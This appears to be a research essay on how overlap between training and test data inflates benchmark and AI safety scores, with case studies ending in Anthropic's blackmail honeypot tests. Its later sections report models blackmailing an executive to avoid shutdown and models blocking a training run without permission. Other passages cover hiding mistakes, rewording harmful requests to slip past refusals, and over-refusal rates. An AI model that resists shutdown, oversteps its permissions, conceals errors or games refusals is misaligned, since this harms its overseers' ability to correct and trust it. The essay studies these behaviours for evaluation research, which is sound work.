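Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also built a system that could only pick a query from the training set and fill in the names. It could not answer questions that needed a new query, so it scored 0 on every query split. On the question splits, it scored 80% on Advising, higher than the copying network, and 95% on a set of questions about restaurants. A system could therefore score high on the question split without being able to write a new query.

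The copying network's errors on Advising fit this explanation. Under the query split, 675 of its 705 answers matched another query in the dataset except for the names. An office assistant with this fault would respond to a new kind of mistake with a confession written for an old kind.

On Academic, a set of questions about research papers, the copying network's score fell only from 81% to 74%. Academic has 185 distinct queries for 196 questions, so the two splits are almost the same. But scores under the query split were poor on IMDB and Yelp, which have similarly little repetition. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that Academic was easier because its questions are simple and combine the same few parts, so a network could assemble new queries from parts it had seen in training.

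They found another exception when they repeated the comparison on two datasets with the answers written in a logical notation instead of SQL. The choice of split made little difference there. They attribute this to the notation following the question's wording more closely, which encourages a model to build answers from parts. There may also be a simpler reason. Some questions that share an SQL query have different logical forms, so the new grouping could separate questions that the old one kept together and again put closely related questions on both sides of the split.

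Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend reporting both splits. The question split measures whether a system handles different wordings, and it is a sufficient test if the dataset covers everything users will ask ($p = 1$ in the formula).

*EHRSQL*, a later benchmark for hospital records, comes closer to that case than most. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked 222 staff at a Korean university hospital what they would like to look up, and turned the replies into 230 question templates. They added dozens of paraphrases per template, many kinds of time expression and values from real databases to produce 24,411 questions. They put every template in the training, validation and test sets. T5, a language model from Google, answered about 95% of the answerable test questions correctly.

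The result is good evidence that T5 handles new wordings and values within known templates. The templates came from a survey of users, so $p$ may even be high at that hospital. But because every template appears in both the training and test sets, the 95% score doesn't measure how T5 handles questions that none of the 222 people thought of. Most safety developers have no such survey to estimate $p$ from.

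Results on another medical benchmark, MIMICSQL, suggest how much template overlap can inflate a score. Its 10,000 questions were made from templates, and each has a human paraphrase. On the original split, T5 retrieved the right result for 92.3% of the template questions and 93.6% of the paraphrases. In *Towards Understanding the Generalization of Medical Text-to-SQL Models and Datasets*, Tarbell, Choo and colleagues (2023) re-split the questions by each database table's role in the query. For example, the table of laboratory tests might appear only as an addition to another table in the training queries, and only as the main table in the test queries. On the new split, T5 fell to 27.8% on the template questions and 50.3% on the paraphrases.

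Tarbell and colleagues set out to create a harder split, so the size of the drop partly reflects their aim. It also depended on what else the model was trained on. When they added a general collection of database questions to the training data, the score on the template questions rose to 83.9%, while the score on the paraphrases stayed at about 49%. Because the drop on a new group can vary even within one dataset, a developer cannot take its size from someone else's results.

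### Prompt templates for language models

These text-to-SQL systems are small and old by current standards. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) provides more recent evidence from four language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh fine-tuned the models to make their answers depend less on how someone phrases an instruction, using 48 datasets that each had several human-written prompt templates. The validation set contained new examples in the training templates, and the test set contained 11 other datasets with their own templates.

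Models trained on several templates per dataset did better than models trained on one. The difference was larger on the validation set, which reused their training templates, than on the test set. Sadrieh concludes that the advantage came largely from covering the templates in training.

One of the training methods rewarded a model for giving similar answers to different phrasings of the same example. On the two Llama models, this method produced the most consistent answers on the validation set, but the advantage disappeared on the test set. The models had become consistent only across the phrasings they had practised. Similarly, a safety developer who rewards honest behaviour under many wordings could get a model that is reliably honest only under those wordings.

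The methods nevertheless ranked in almost the same order on both sets, in line with Hardt's observation that rankings carry over better than absolute scores. But the test set differs from the validation set in its tasks as well as its templates, and some tasks, such as summarising, produce lower scores whatever the template. Sadrieh therefore does not compare absolute scores across the two sets, and these results do not measure how much a new template alone lowers scores.

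### Pages from the same manuscript

A study of old handwriting provides a cleaner measurement. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin, 2026) describes an image-recognition network trained to sort photographed pages into 14 types of medieval Hebrew script. The dataset had 715 pages from 171 manuscripts. A scholar would want to use such a network on manuscripts outside its training data.

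They tested the same type of network in two ways, each time dividing the pages into five parts and using each part once as the test. When they assigned pages to the parts individually, the network named the right script for 97.2% of them. When they assigned whole manuscripts, it was right for 54.1%. The difference is 43.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 35.9 to 50.1. They calculated the interval by resampling manuscripts instead of pages, because several pages of one manuscript are not independent evidence.

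When pages were randomly assigned to splits one by one, between 169 and 171 of the 171 manuscripts had pages in the training data each time, even though half of them have four pages or fewer.

Naryzhnyi and colleagues also found signs that the network was recognising manuscripts. Some image patches showed only things like bare margins or binding, with no writing from which to identify the script. The network still gave the right script for 72.8% of these patches if it had trained on other pages of the manuscript, compared with 24.6% if it had not. To remove such cues, the researchers reduced the images to pure ink and pure background and trained again. The difference between the two ways of testing was still 39.3 points. Removing the most obvious cue had left others in place, so varying the names and tone of a template may not be enough to fix template overlap.

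The network was also overconfident on new manuscripts, where its average confidence was 70% but its accuracy was only 54%. When the training data included other pages of the same manuscripts, its confidence was 92% and its accuracy 97%, so the random split hid the overconfidence too.

Even the 54.1% may be too high. The dataset's creators set aside 41 manuscripts as an official test. The network scored only 39.0% on them, with an interval from 25.6% to 52.8%. These manuscripts do not seem to be harder, since the network scored 57.6% on the same ones in the five-part test by manuscript. But in that test it could train on some of the 41 while being tested on others, and it had about 570 training pages instead of 400. Naryzhnyi and colleagues conclude that their split by manuscript is probably optimistic for entirely new material. The office developers would face the same problem if they held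 out templates but not seed scenarios.

However, some of the 43 points may come from having less variety to learn from. Splitting by manuscript leaves only 136 or 137 manuscripts for training, while the random split leaves nearly all of them. The study cannot separate this effect from the loss of familiar manuscripts. Likewise, office developers who hold out two of their ten seed scenarios train on only eight. If they then train a final version on all ten, it may do somewhat better on new kinds of mistake than the test suggested.

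### Choosing the wrong groups

Manuscripts are an obvious way to group pages, but the right grouping is much harder to guess in other data. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) found this with encrypted internet traffic in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*. The task is to identify what kind of service someone is using from the sizes and timing of data packets, without reading their contents. The scores below are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight.

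One of their datasets contains four weeks of connections from a national research network. A random split gave a score of 0.781. The score was 0.780 when all the connections from one day stayed on the same side of the split, 0.781 when the test connections were later than the training ones, and 0.779 when each user's address stayed on one side. None of these differences was statistically significant over eight runs. Keeping each server on one side lowered the score to 0.588.

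A researcher who grouped the connections by day, as careful practice in the field would suggest, would have seen no drop in the score and might have concluded that the random split was sound. Surprisingly, the overlap between users in training and test did not affect the score either, even though a third of the 48,072 user addresses appeared on more than one day.

Results were quite different on the other dataset, which consists of 75 recordings from a 5G network, each of a single app. The score was 0.992 under a random split and 0.567 when each recording was entirely in training or entirely in test. Part of that drop has another cause, which is that some apps have only one or two recordings, so holding out a recording can mean holding out an entire app. In one split, all the traffic from the game Roblox was in the test set, while the only other app in its category was in training.

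As a quick check before training a full model, Sharma and colleagues suggest fitting a very simple one to a single label, such as the server's address, to see how well that label alone predicts the answer. On the 5G data, the identity of the recording scored 0.983 under the random split and exactly 0 when no recording appeared in both the training and test sets. On the research network, the server's address scored 0.772 under the random split and 0.026 when no server appeared in both sets. Their rule is to use the split under which all such scores collapse.

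The rule does not always give a clear answer. On the research network, the server name still gave a score of 0.791 even with the servers split by address, because the dataset's creators had derived the categories from those names. Under a strict reading of the rule, none of the splits would be good enough.

The office episodes can also be grouped by template, seed scenario, fictional company, software tool, or the language model that wrote the text. If the developers held out companies and saw no drop in score, they could rule out only that the assistant depended on company names. The quick check also applies to the 500 mistake-free episodes they added earlier. If those episodes have their own templates, the template alone perfectly predicts whether there is anything to disclose.

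### Overlap that hardly mattered

A large amount of overlap was almost harmless in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-checked reasoning. The study trained a language model to judge translations of word problems into formal logic. Given a problem and a proposed translation, the model estimates whether the translation is equivalent to a reference version that it is not shown. Such a judge could serve as a reward model, which scores another model's work during training.

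The test had 950 proposed translations of 197 problems. No test problem shared an identification number with a training problem, but when Singh and colleagues compared the texts, they found that 298 of the 950 rows (31.4%) used a problem statement that also appeared in training under a different number. The model's AUC was 0.961 on the full test and 0.955 on the 652 rows with new problem statements.

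With $s = 0.314$ and $p = 0$, the formula implies that an overstatement of 0.006 means the model did better on the repeated problems by only about 0.006 / 0.314 ≈ 0.02. This is approximate because AUC is not an average over rows. The difference is probably small because the repeated text did not give away the answer. The model has to judge a pair, and the same problem can come with a correct or a faulty translation. A repeated office episode would be more of a problem, because there the situation largely determines the right response.

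Comparing texts would not detect two problems with the same structure but different numbers, so the 652 remaining rows may still include variants of training problems. Singh and colleagues also tested the model on six collections with other styles of formal reasoning, where its AUC ranged from 0.964 down to 0.642. The faults in these collections were artificial edits, while those in the main test were real translation errors, so either this difference or the change of style could explain the lower scores. On some of the collections, the score fell far more than it did when the repeated text was removed.

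### Overlap as a hypothesis

The differences found in these studies ranged from close to zero to more than 40 percentage points, and the amount of overlap did not reliably predict their size. Shared servers affected the traffic scores, but shared users did not. Finding the same templates in a safety environment's training and test sets is therefore a good reason to suspect an inflated result, but not proof of one. To check, developers have to measure the gain on groups the model has not seen, and try more than one way of forming those groups.

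Evaluators also need to test the assistant on both familiar and new scenarios before training. Suppose the untrained assistant hides 20% of its mistakes in familiar scenarios and 40% in new ones, and the trained assistant hides 10% and 30%. The new scenarios were harder from the start, and the assistant improved by 10 points in both, so the overlap has not inflated the gain. It would still be misleading to advertise that the assistant hides only 10% of its mistakes, because it hides 30% in new scenarios.

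## Repeated templates and surface cues in safety data

Template overlap inflates a score when a model learns something that works only on the training templates. In safety data this is often a surface cue, such as an alarming word, a sentence pattern or a fixed prompt layout, that happens to appear in the cases where the model should behave differently.

Suppose the office developers want to give the assistant a chance to confess. In the 2,000 episodes with a mistake, the manager ends each prompt by asking, "Anything I should know before I send this?" In the 500 episodes without a mistake, the manager only says thank you. The assistant can now get a perfect score by owning up whenever it has made a mistake or by owning up whenever the manager asks. Training rewards both rules equally, and no number of held-out episodes from the same templates can show which one the assistant has learned.

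To find out, the developers need episodes with a mistake but no question, and episodes with a question but no mistake. These are invented results for an assistant that mostly reacts to the question. They show how often it owns up to a mistake:

| | Manager asks | Manager does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant made a mistake | 97% | 35% |
| Assistant made no mistake | 40% | 1% |

The original templates only produce episodes for the top left and bottom right cells, where the assistant looks almost perfect. In the other two cells, it hides 65% of its mistakes when nobody asks, and confesses in 40% of episodes when somebody asks and nothing is wrong. The developers would not have found this problem by searching their files for stray timestamps and similar errors, because real managers do ask such questions.

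### Alarming words and near-duplicates

Much of the public safety data tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. AdvBench and HarmBench are two of the most widely used sets, and several later benchmarks reuse their material. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in the two sets combined and found a heavy concentration of what they call triggering cues. Some are alarming on their own, such as "steal" or "commit identity theft". Others, such as "without getting caught", use ordinary words and signal bad intent only as part of a request. They argue that people with bad intentions rarely use such cues. Some surely do, but a set made up largely of these requests is weak evidence about how a model treats requests without the cues.

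They also measured duplication by comparing every pair of requests within a dataset. They counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other reached a threshold, which they varied from 0.7 to 0.99. Since no threshold is obviously right, they did the same with an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's 520 requests were duplicates, compared with just over 6% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, at 16%, compared with 3.5% in its mathematics sample. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench still counted as duplicates.

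If a developer trained on a random 80% of AdvBench and tested on the rest, at least 71% of the test requests would have a near-duplicate in the training set. About 89% of the test requests have at least one near-duplicate, and each near-duplicate has about a 0.8 probability of being in the training set (0.89 × 0.8 ≈ 0.71).

To see how much the cues mattered, Golchin and Wetter reworded the requests to remove them while keeping the harmful aim. They counted a request as a successful attack if a language model judge rated the response both harmful and usable in practice. Averaged over the models they tested, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% with the original requests and 87.54% with the reworded ones. On HarmBench, the rewording raised it from 10.55% to 79.10%. On StrongREJECT, which they had not used to develop the rewording, the rate was 3.54% before and 88.06% after.

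A low rate on the original requests did not guarantee a low rate on requests with the same aim in calmer language. It is less certain how much of the rise came from the missing words, because the rewording changed other things as well. Golchin and Wetter also infer that companies' private tests and training methods depend on similar cues, because models from different companies all showed the effect. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

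### Sentence patterns as cues

A model can also pick up on grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns, which they define as sequences of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a name. They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place belongs to or what job a person had. The facts in each subject area were always written in that area's own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on facts written in the area's usual pattern and in another area's pattern.

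The largest instruction-tuned model, with 13 billion parameters, answered correctly 94% of the time in the usual pattern and 40% of the time in a borrowed one. Testing it only in the training patterns would have missed this 54-point drop. The smallest model dropped 51 points, so greater size did not help.

In another variant, Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their opposites, and the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. When they used random words with the right parts of speech instead, this fell to 13%. The pattern could therefore override a sentence's meaning, but it rarely produced the original answer when the words made no sense together.

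Shaib and colleagues built this training data to link pattern and subject perfectly, unlike ordinary data. Results were mixed for models they had not trained. When judging the mood of tweets, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48% if the instructions used borrowed patterns but kept their meaning, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% both ways. In a separate case study, they found that links between pattern and subject could also undermine refusals in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and a version of GPT-4o. Safety developers who write all their harmful requests in a handful of sentence patterns therefore risk training a model that refuses such requests mainly when they use those patterns.

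### A widely published prompt

The wording of a single famous prompt can matter too. In a test scenario that researchers published in 2024, a model under pressure can trade on inside information and deceive its supervisors about the trade. Other researchers later reworded the scenario in 200 ways that kept its meaning, with 50 versions in each of four length groups, from much shorter than the original to much longer. They ran every version 100 times on each of several models.

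Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the rules in any version. Llama 3.3 broke them in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but in about 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 broke them in 0% of runs with the much shorter versions and about 30% with the slightly shorter ones.

Two newer models looked worse on the published prompt than on most of its rewordings, although having a published test in the training data would be expected to make a model look safer than it is. The models may have picked up text describing how an earlier model misbehaved in this scenario, but nobody has established the cause. The scenario included a canary string, a marker that lets developers filter a text out of their training data. Length may also play a part, since rewordings about as long as the original also raised the rate of misbehavior, and a much shorter version may leave out some of the pressure on the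 model. Whatever the cause, testing only the published prompt would have misrepresented both models.

### Training on procedures

Three training studies from 2026 disclose enough about their overlap to show what each of their tests can support. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to follow procedures when it uses software tools. Their rules are statements in temporal logic, a formal language about the order of events, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the model keeps:

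$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

The tools do simple arithmetic and have neutral names. Each template fixes a procedure, such as processing every item in a list and sending even results to one tool and odd results to another. The training set has 300 examples from 15 short templates. Elkoussy and Perez tested the model on several smaller held-out sets and on a benchmark of 12 longer templates, which they sorted by their relation to the training templates. Four have a simplified version in training, seven share motifs with training templates, such as a loop or a branch, and one has no counterpart and uses tools that never occur in training.

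| Test | Runs | Correct answers before training | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training templates, new numbers | 83 | 4.8% | 67.5% | 62.7 points |
| Training patterns, renamed tools | 39 | 23.1% | 61.5% | 38.4 points |
| Two templates kept out of training | 39 | 7.7% | 46.2% | 38.5 points |
| Benchmark, simplified version in training | 120 | 30.0% | 73.3% | 43.3 points |
| Benchmark, shared motifs | 210 | 4.2% | 49.5% | 45.3 points |
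| Benchmark, no counterpart | 30 | 13.3% | 46.7% | 33.4 points |

The gain on new numbers was 24 points larger than the gain on the two withheld templates. Differences in difficulty between the templates may explain part of this gap, but we would also expect such a gap if some of the improvement were specific to the practised templates. The withheld templates are also less new than the paper's label, "unseen-pattern", suggests, because both share motifs with training templates, according to Elkoussy and Perez's own map of the overlap. They are comparable to a new office template written from a familiar seed scenario.

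The benchmark results are more reassuring for answers than for compliance. Compliance rose by 0.26 where training contained a simplified version, by 0.20 where the templates shared motifs, and by 0.12 where there was no counterpart.

Elkoussy and Perez treat the last row as their strongest evidence that the model learned a transferable skill. It is the right kind of test, but it covers only 30 runs of a single template, on which correct answers rose from 4 to 14. Gains in the smaller tests ranged from plus 100 points on one training template to minus 71 on another, although the second figure comes from only seven runs, so the result for one uncovered template is a poor guide to the next. The model also made about half as many tool calls on the uncovered template as before, so it may have learned a general habit of staying on task. That would still be useful, but it is a simpler skill than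 following an unfamiliar procedure.

### Training on household hazards

In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check a household robot's next action against a picture of the room. Watering a plant, for example, is dangerous if a power strip is below it. The researchers defined 24 patterns of risk, experts wrote 5 to 10 seed scenarios for each, and GPT-5.1 wrote more. An image generator then made the pictures. One test uses 563 held-out cases from this material, and the other uses 329 real photographs with new scenarios that the researchers wrote by hand.

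Choi and colleagues measured the overlap between each test and the training data in three ways:

- About 20% of the objects in the held-out set never occur in training, compared with 17% of those in the photographs.
- They reduced each action to a template, such as "pick up" followed by any object. Of the held-out set's templates, 53% occur in training word for word, compared with 30% for the photographs.
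- They compared the descriptions of hazard and action by computer. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 10% of the held-out cases and 9% of the photographs had a close match in training.

They conclude from the last figures that most test scenarios are new to the model. At a threshold of 0.7, however, the shares with a match are 66% and 55%, so this conclusion depends on the choice of threshold.

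Apart from the action templates, these measures hardly distinguish the two tests. The gains from training differ much more. They can be calculated by comparing the trained models with the untrained versions of the same size:

| Model and task | Gain on held-out cases | Gain on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters: is the action risky? | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 2 billion: what type of risk? | 27.0 points | 7.1 points |
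| 2 billion: what is the hazard? | 9.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 4 billion: is the action risky? | 12.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 4 billion: what type of risk? | 14.1 points | −0.7 points |
| 4 billion: what is the hazard? | 1.5 points | 4.1 points |

In five of the six rows, the gain was larger on cases from the training pipeline. The change from generated pictures to photographs may explain some of this, so template overlap may not be the only reason. The gain on photographs is modest. Of the 329 cases, 179 are risky, so a model that always answered "risky" would be right 54.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the larger trained model. That model did raise fewer false alarms than many general-purpose models, which overall accuracy does not show.

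Choi and colleagues take the strong correlation between models' scores on the two tests as a sign that the synthetic data is realistic. But as with Hardt's benchmarks, models can rank similarly on both tests even if the size of an improvement doesn't carry over from one to the other. Their appendix also calls the held-out set "out-of-distribution" and the photographs "in-distribution", which is backwards given how they made the two sets. It would be clearer to state what changed between training and test.

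### Training across languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *HOW I ALIGNED YOUR MODEL*, used templates to extend refusal training to languages with little safety data. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English request with slots, translates the rest, and fills the slots with harmful, locally specific or harmless terms. The researchers split 2,500 requests from the public dataset WildGuardMix into 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. The split was group-disjoint, meaning that it assigned whole groups instead of single episodes, so every translation and variant stayed on the same side as its original request.

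They also expanded 200 HarmBench requests into 60 languages, 16 of which were absent from the training data. They used these requests only for testing, so the test set shared no templates with the training data. The test therefore changed the language and the original request together.

After two stages of training, the average attack success rate on the HarmBench material fell from 10.3% to 1.4% for Apertus-8B, from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo-3-7B. It fell to nearly the same level in the 16 new languages as in the others. This is good evidence that the training did not merely teach refusals language by language. It also makes memorised templates an unlikely explanation, although splitting the data by original request can still put two requests for much the same thing on opposite sides of the split.

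However, the same pipeline produced both the training and the test prompts, so both could contain the same recurring phrasing. Neuwinger and colleagues also ran tests built by other researchers. On PolyTox, a multilingual test of toxic language, the rate improved from 7.0% to 5.7% for Olmo but worsened from 4.7% to 5.8% for Apertus and from 4.4% to 6.1% for Llama. On AyaRT, a multilingual set of harmful requests, all three improved, but none had started above 2.1%. Producing toxic language differs from complying with a harmful request, so the PolyTox results do not directly contradict the large drop on the pipeline's own prompts, but they show that the improvement did not extend to all aspects of safety.

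For both Llama and Apertus, the pipeline's own harmless prompts would also have been a poor guide to how training changed excessive refusal. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled the HarmBench templates with harmless terms, Llama wrongly refused 4.5% of the requests before training and 5.3% after it. On OR-Bench, an independent test of excessive refusal, its refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of the new refusals may be correct, because the researchers found that about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts they examined were harmful. Apertus's refusal rate on OR-Bench fell from 82.6% to 34.6%.

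### The case for templates

Templates make it possible to change one thing at a time. A developer writes two versions of a scenario that differ in a single factor and compares the model's behaviour. If $y_t(1)$ and $y_t(0)$ record the behaviour in template $t$ with and without the factor, its average effect over $T$ templates is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,[\,y_t(1) - y_t(0)\,].$$

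Each template's difficulty cancels out because it is the same in both versions. In the office table, the manager's question raises the rate of owning up by 97 − 35 = 62 points when there is a mistake. The question would have no effect on an assistant that looked only for mistakes. Measuring this effect with unrelated scenarios would take many more of them, and developers could never be sure that nothing else differed.

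The household study used the same idea. For a dangerous scene, it included one version in which the robot does something safe, such as moving the power strip, and another in which the action is the same but the hazard is gone. Gemini-2.5-Pro caught most of the risky cases, so it would have scored well on a test with only dangerous scenes, but it also labeled 83.3% of the benign ones risky.

Developers can also use this control to remove a cue from the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues noticed that without a correction, their safety data would pair short task requests almost only with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse short requests. They added 25,103 short, harmless requests with helpful answers to prevent this.

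Templates also improve coverage. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts, which would have been very expensive to write by hand in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the English originals but with 13.7% of the translated prompts. Filling each template in several ways also helped, because a model often failed on some fillings and not on others. Scoring only one filling per template would have missed roughly half of the templates on which a model could fail.

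Labels are easy to produce when a program fills the slots in a template. In the procedure study, the program that generated a task also carried it out, so it could produce the correct answer and the list of rules without a human or a language model as judge. Labels for ordinary language are less reliable. When native or fluent speakers checked a sample of the multilingual prompts, they agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often rejected a harmless label because the request still sounded harmful with harmless words in its slots. A matched pair is of little use if its two versions do not differ in the way the developer intended.

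A template-based test is the right way to check a claim about a specific factor, such as whether a model treats the same request differently in another language. It is also good for finding failures, because a model that fails on a familiar template does so despite having trained on it, though success on that template might not carry over to other cases. It is enough on its own if deployment will only involve cases like those in the templates. The office developers could use their 40 templates to test whether the assistant's honesty depends on the manager's question, but not to estimate how often it will hide mistakes in an ordinary working week.

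## Safety training that resembles its own test

In the cases so far, developers took their test from the same pool of scenarios as their training data. Overlap can also arise when a model fails a test and its developers write training scenarios that resemble the test, then run it again. Anthropic did this with its Claude models and then compared the result with training on quite different material.

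### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies worked as agents, acting through software tools instead of only talking to a user. In the best-known scenario, a model reads a company's email and learns that its operators are about to shut it down and that the man in charge is having an affair. It can blackmail him to stay in operation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. A test like this, which gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, is called a honeypot evaluation.

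*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of the same work, describes attempts to remove this behaviour. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, used in many of the experiments, misbehaved in 22% of runs. Anthropic had finished its pretraining (the first stage, on a large body of text) before publishing the scenarios, so they could not have been in the pretraining data.

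The team concluded that the safety training of the Claude 4 models had a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. Some of the good behaviour also depended on a surface cue, the AI's name. In variants of the research-sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

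### Training on near-copies

For the first remedy, Claude wrote tens of thousands of training scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI's work. The team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not act unethically, totaling 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Training on them lowered the misalignment rate on the real honeypots only from 22% to 15%, although every transcript showed an assistant refusing to act unethically in a very similar situation.

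The team then improved the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation, while generating them. These instructions called for openness, respect for rules and deference to human decisions. The team removed them before training, so the model learned from the responses alone. The assistant declined the bait with or without the instructions, but it explained more of its reasons with them. In one transcript, it reasons that changing performance data would be falsification and plans to object to the unfair criterion through proper channels. Training on the best of these datasets lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger version with about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

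The problem looked almost solved on the honeypots alone. Anthropic also had an automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour and had not served as a model for the training scenarios. The summary of *Teaching Claude Why* states that honeypot training did not reduce misalignment on this audit, but the next sentence denies only a substantial reduction in general. The caption of the audit chart makes the still narrower claim that a model trained on other data did best in the overall category "Misaligned behavior". Together, these statements support a ranking on one overall measure, but they do not establish how large the gap was or that honeypot training helped in no category.

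### Training on advice

The other data consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. The assistant has no goal of its own at stake and takes no action. In one, a security architect for a power grid complains that attackers exploit a rule requiring staff to approve any automated defence that affects more than 10% of the network. He asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to pick a number because the decision belongs to the people who run the grid. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers and looking for ways to speed up approvals.

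A model trained on three million tokens of such advice did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies of them, and it did better on the audit. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the first model's misalignment rate as zero, but a later comparison implies about 1%.

The team knew about the test when it developed the advice data. It began by giving a language model a summary of the behaviour it was worried about, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests. It also tried many datasets and compared their honeypot scores, so the honeypots had partly become validation data. The audit result is therefore more independent than the honeypot result, though the audit's details are less clear.

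Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from those honeypots it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, including how readily they recognise a test, so the comparison is only supporting evidence.

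Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These include Haiku 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the test, and later models that were not, so the score can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of training. The scenarios are also well known. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of them on four recent models, with only three runs per condition, and no model took the harmful action. The paper attributes this result to the scenarios' long public exposure and calls for harder, less public ones.

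### What a distant gain implies

The case for distant training data is an argument about evidence, and Bayes' rule makes it precise. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that training made the model better in general, and $N$ the hypothesis that it only taught the model to handle cases like those in training. After a gain on the test, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{gain})}{P(N \mid \text{gain})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(\text{gain} \mid G)}{P(\text{gain} \mid N)}.$$

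If the test resembles the training data, a gain is likely under both hypotheses, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the result hardly changes the odds. If the test is very different, a gain might instead have a probability of 0.6 under $G$ and 0.1 under $N$. A developer who gave general improvement a 25% chance beforehand should then raise that to 67% after seeing a gain. Seeing no gain should lower it only to about 13%, since even a general improvement might not show up on such a different test. These probabilities are invented, and in practice nobody knows them exactly. The calculation also fails if something else, such as more frequent refusals, could raise the score on the very different test.

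Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test makes misalignment harder to detect, because the developer can no longer rely on that test to reveal it. The office developers could avoid this by training their assistant on conversations in which employees ask whether to own up to an error. They could then still use all 2,000 office episodes as a test, since none would share a template with the training data.

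### Objections to the comparison

Anthropic built both the audit and the two kinds of training data. This could favour the advice data, because Claude had rewritten the responses in it to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. If the audit rewards the same conduct, part of the advantage comes from that shared standard, not from distance. An audit by an outside group would be better evidence.

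New scenarios also help, even when Anthropic staff help write them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for failures that the earlier work had missed. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to a planned training run and can interfere with it. Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 0% on the original honeypots, blocked or altered the run without permission in 8 of 20 attempts. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 and Opus 4.7 in 2. All three told the team what they had done, which makes this much milder than blackmail or secret sabotage. The rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers developed the scenario partly on Opus 4.5. They do show that a model can score perfectly on the old honeypots and still often act without permission elsewhere.

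A more serious problem is that the datasets differed in quality as well as in distance from the test. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice responses, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%, so distant data was not enough by itself. Training on honeypot responses written with added instructions, but also without the rewriting step, gave a rate of about 3%. The comparison is rough because the honeypot set was about ten times larger, but it suggests that training close to the test does help on the test when the responses are of similar quality. These results don't show how well honeypot data would have done with the full rewriting.

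This objection weakens the explanation of why the advice data was so efficient more than it weakens the argument about evidence. Whatever made the advice responses good, the model did not practise on honeypots in this training, so its low rate on them cannot come from practice on near-copies.

Data quality also depends on more than removing bad actions. The model learned little from the 10,000 filtered transcripts, even though they contained only correct decisions. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related problem with synthetic transcripts of agents, in which models still picked up misalignment from the data after harmful actions were filtered out.

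Finally, narrow training may be appropriate for a narrow fault. Kutasov and colleagues accept it for problems such as one specific jailbreak, where the cases in the test are the ones that matter in deployment. They decided against it here because they regard blackmail in a fictional company as a symptom of a broader failure. If they were wrong, the low honeypot score would be most of what they needed.

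Tests close to the training data are still necessary, because safety training can make a model less aligned in the area it covers. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes four models trained on well-behaved examples in areas such as privacy. Misalignment rose on the matching tests for all four, but mostly not in other areas or on general alignment benchmarks. A developer who ran only tests unlike the training data would have missed the increase.

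### From chat to agents

Several studies have measured how far the effects of training generalise, and many of them start by training a model to behave badly. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Researchers can then apply safety training and test where the bad behaviour remains.

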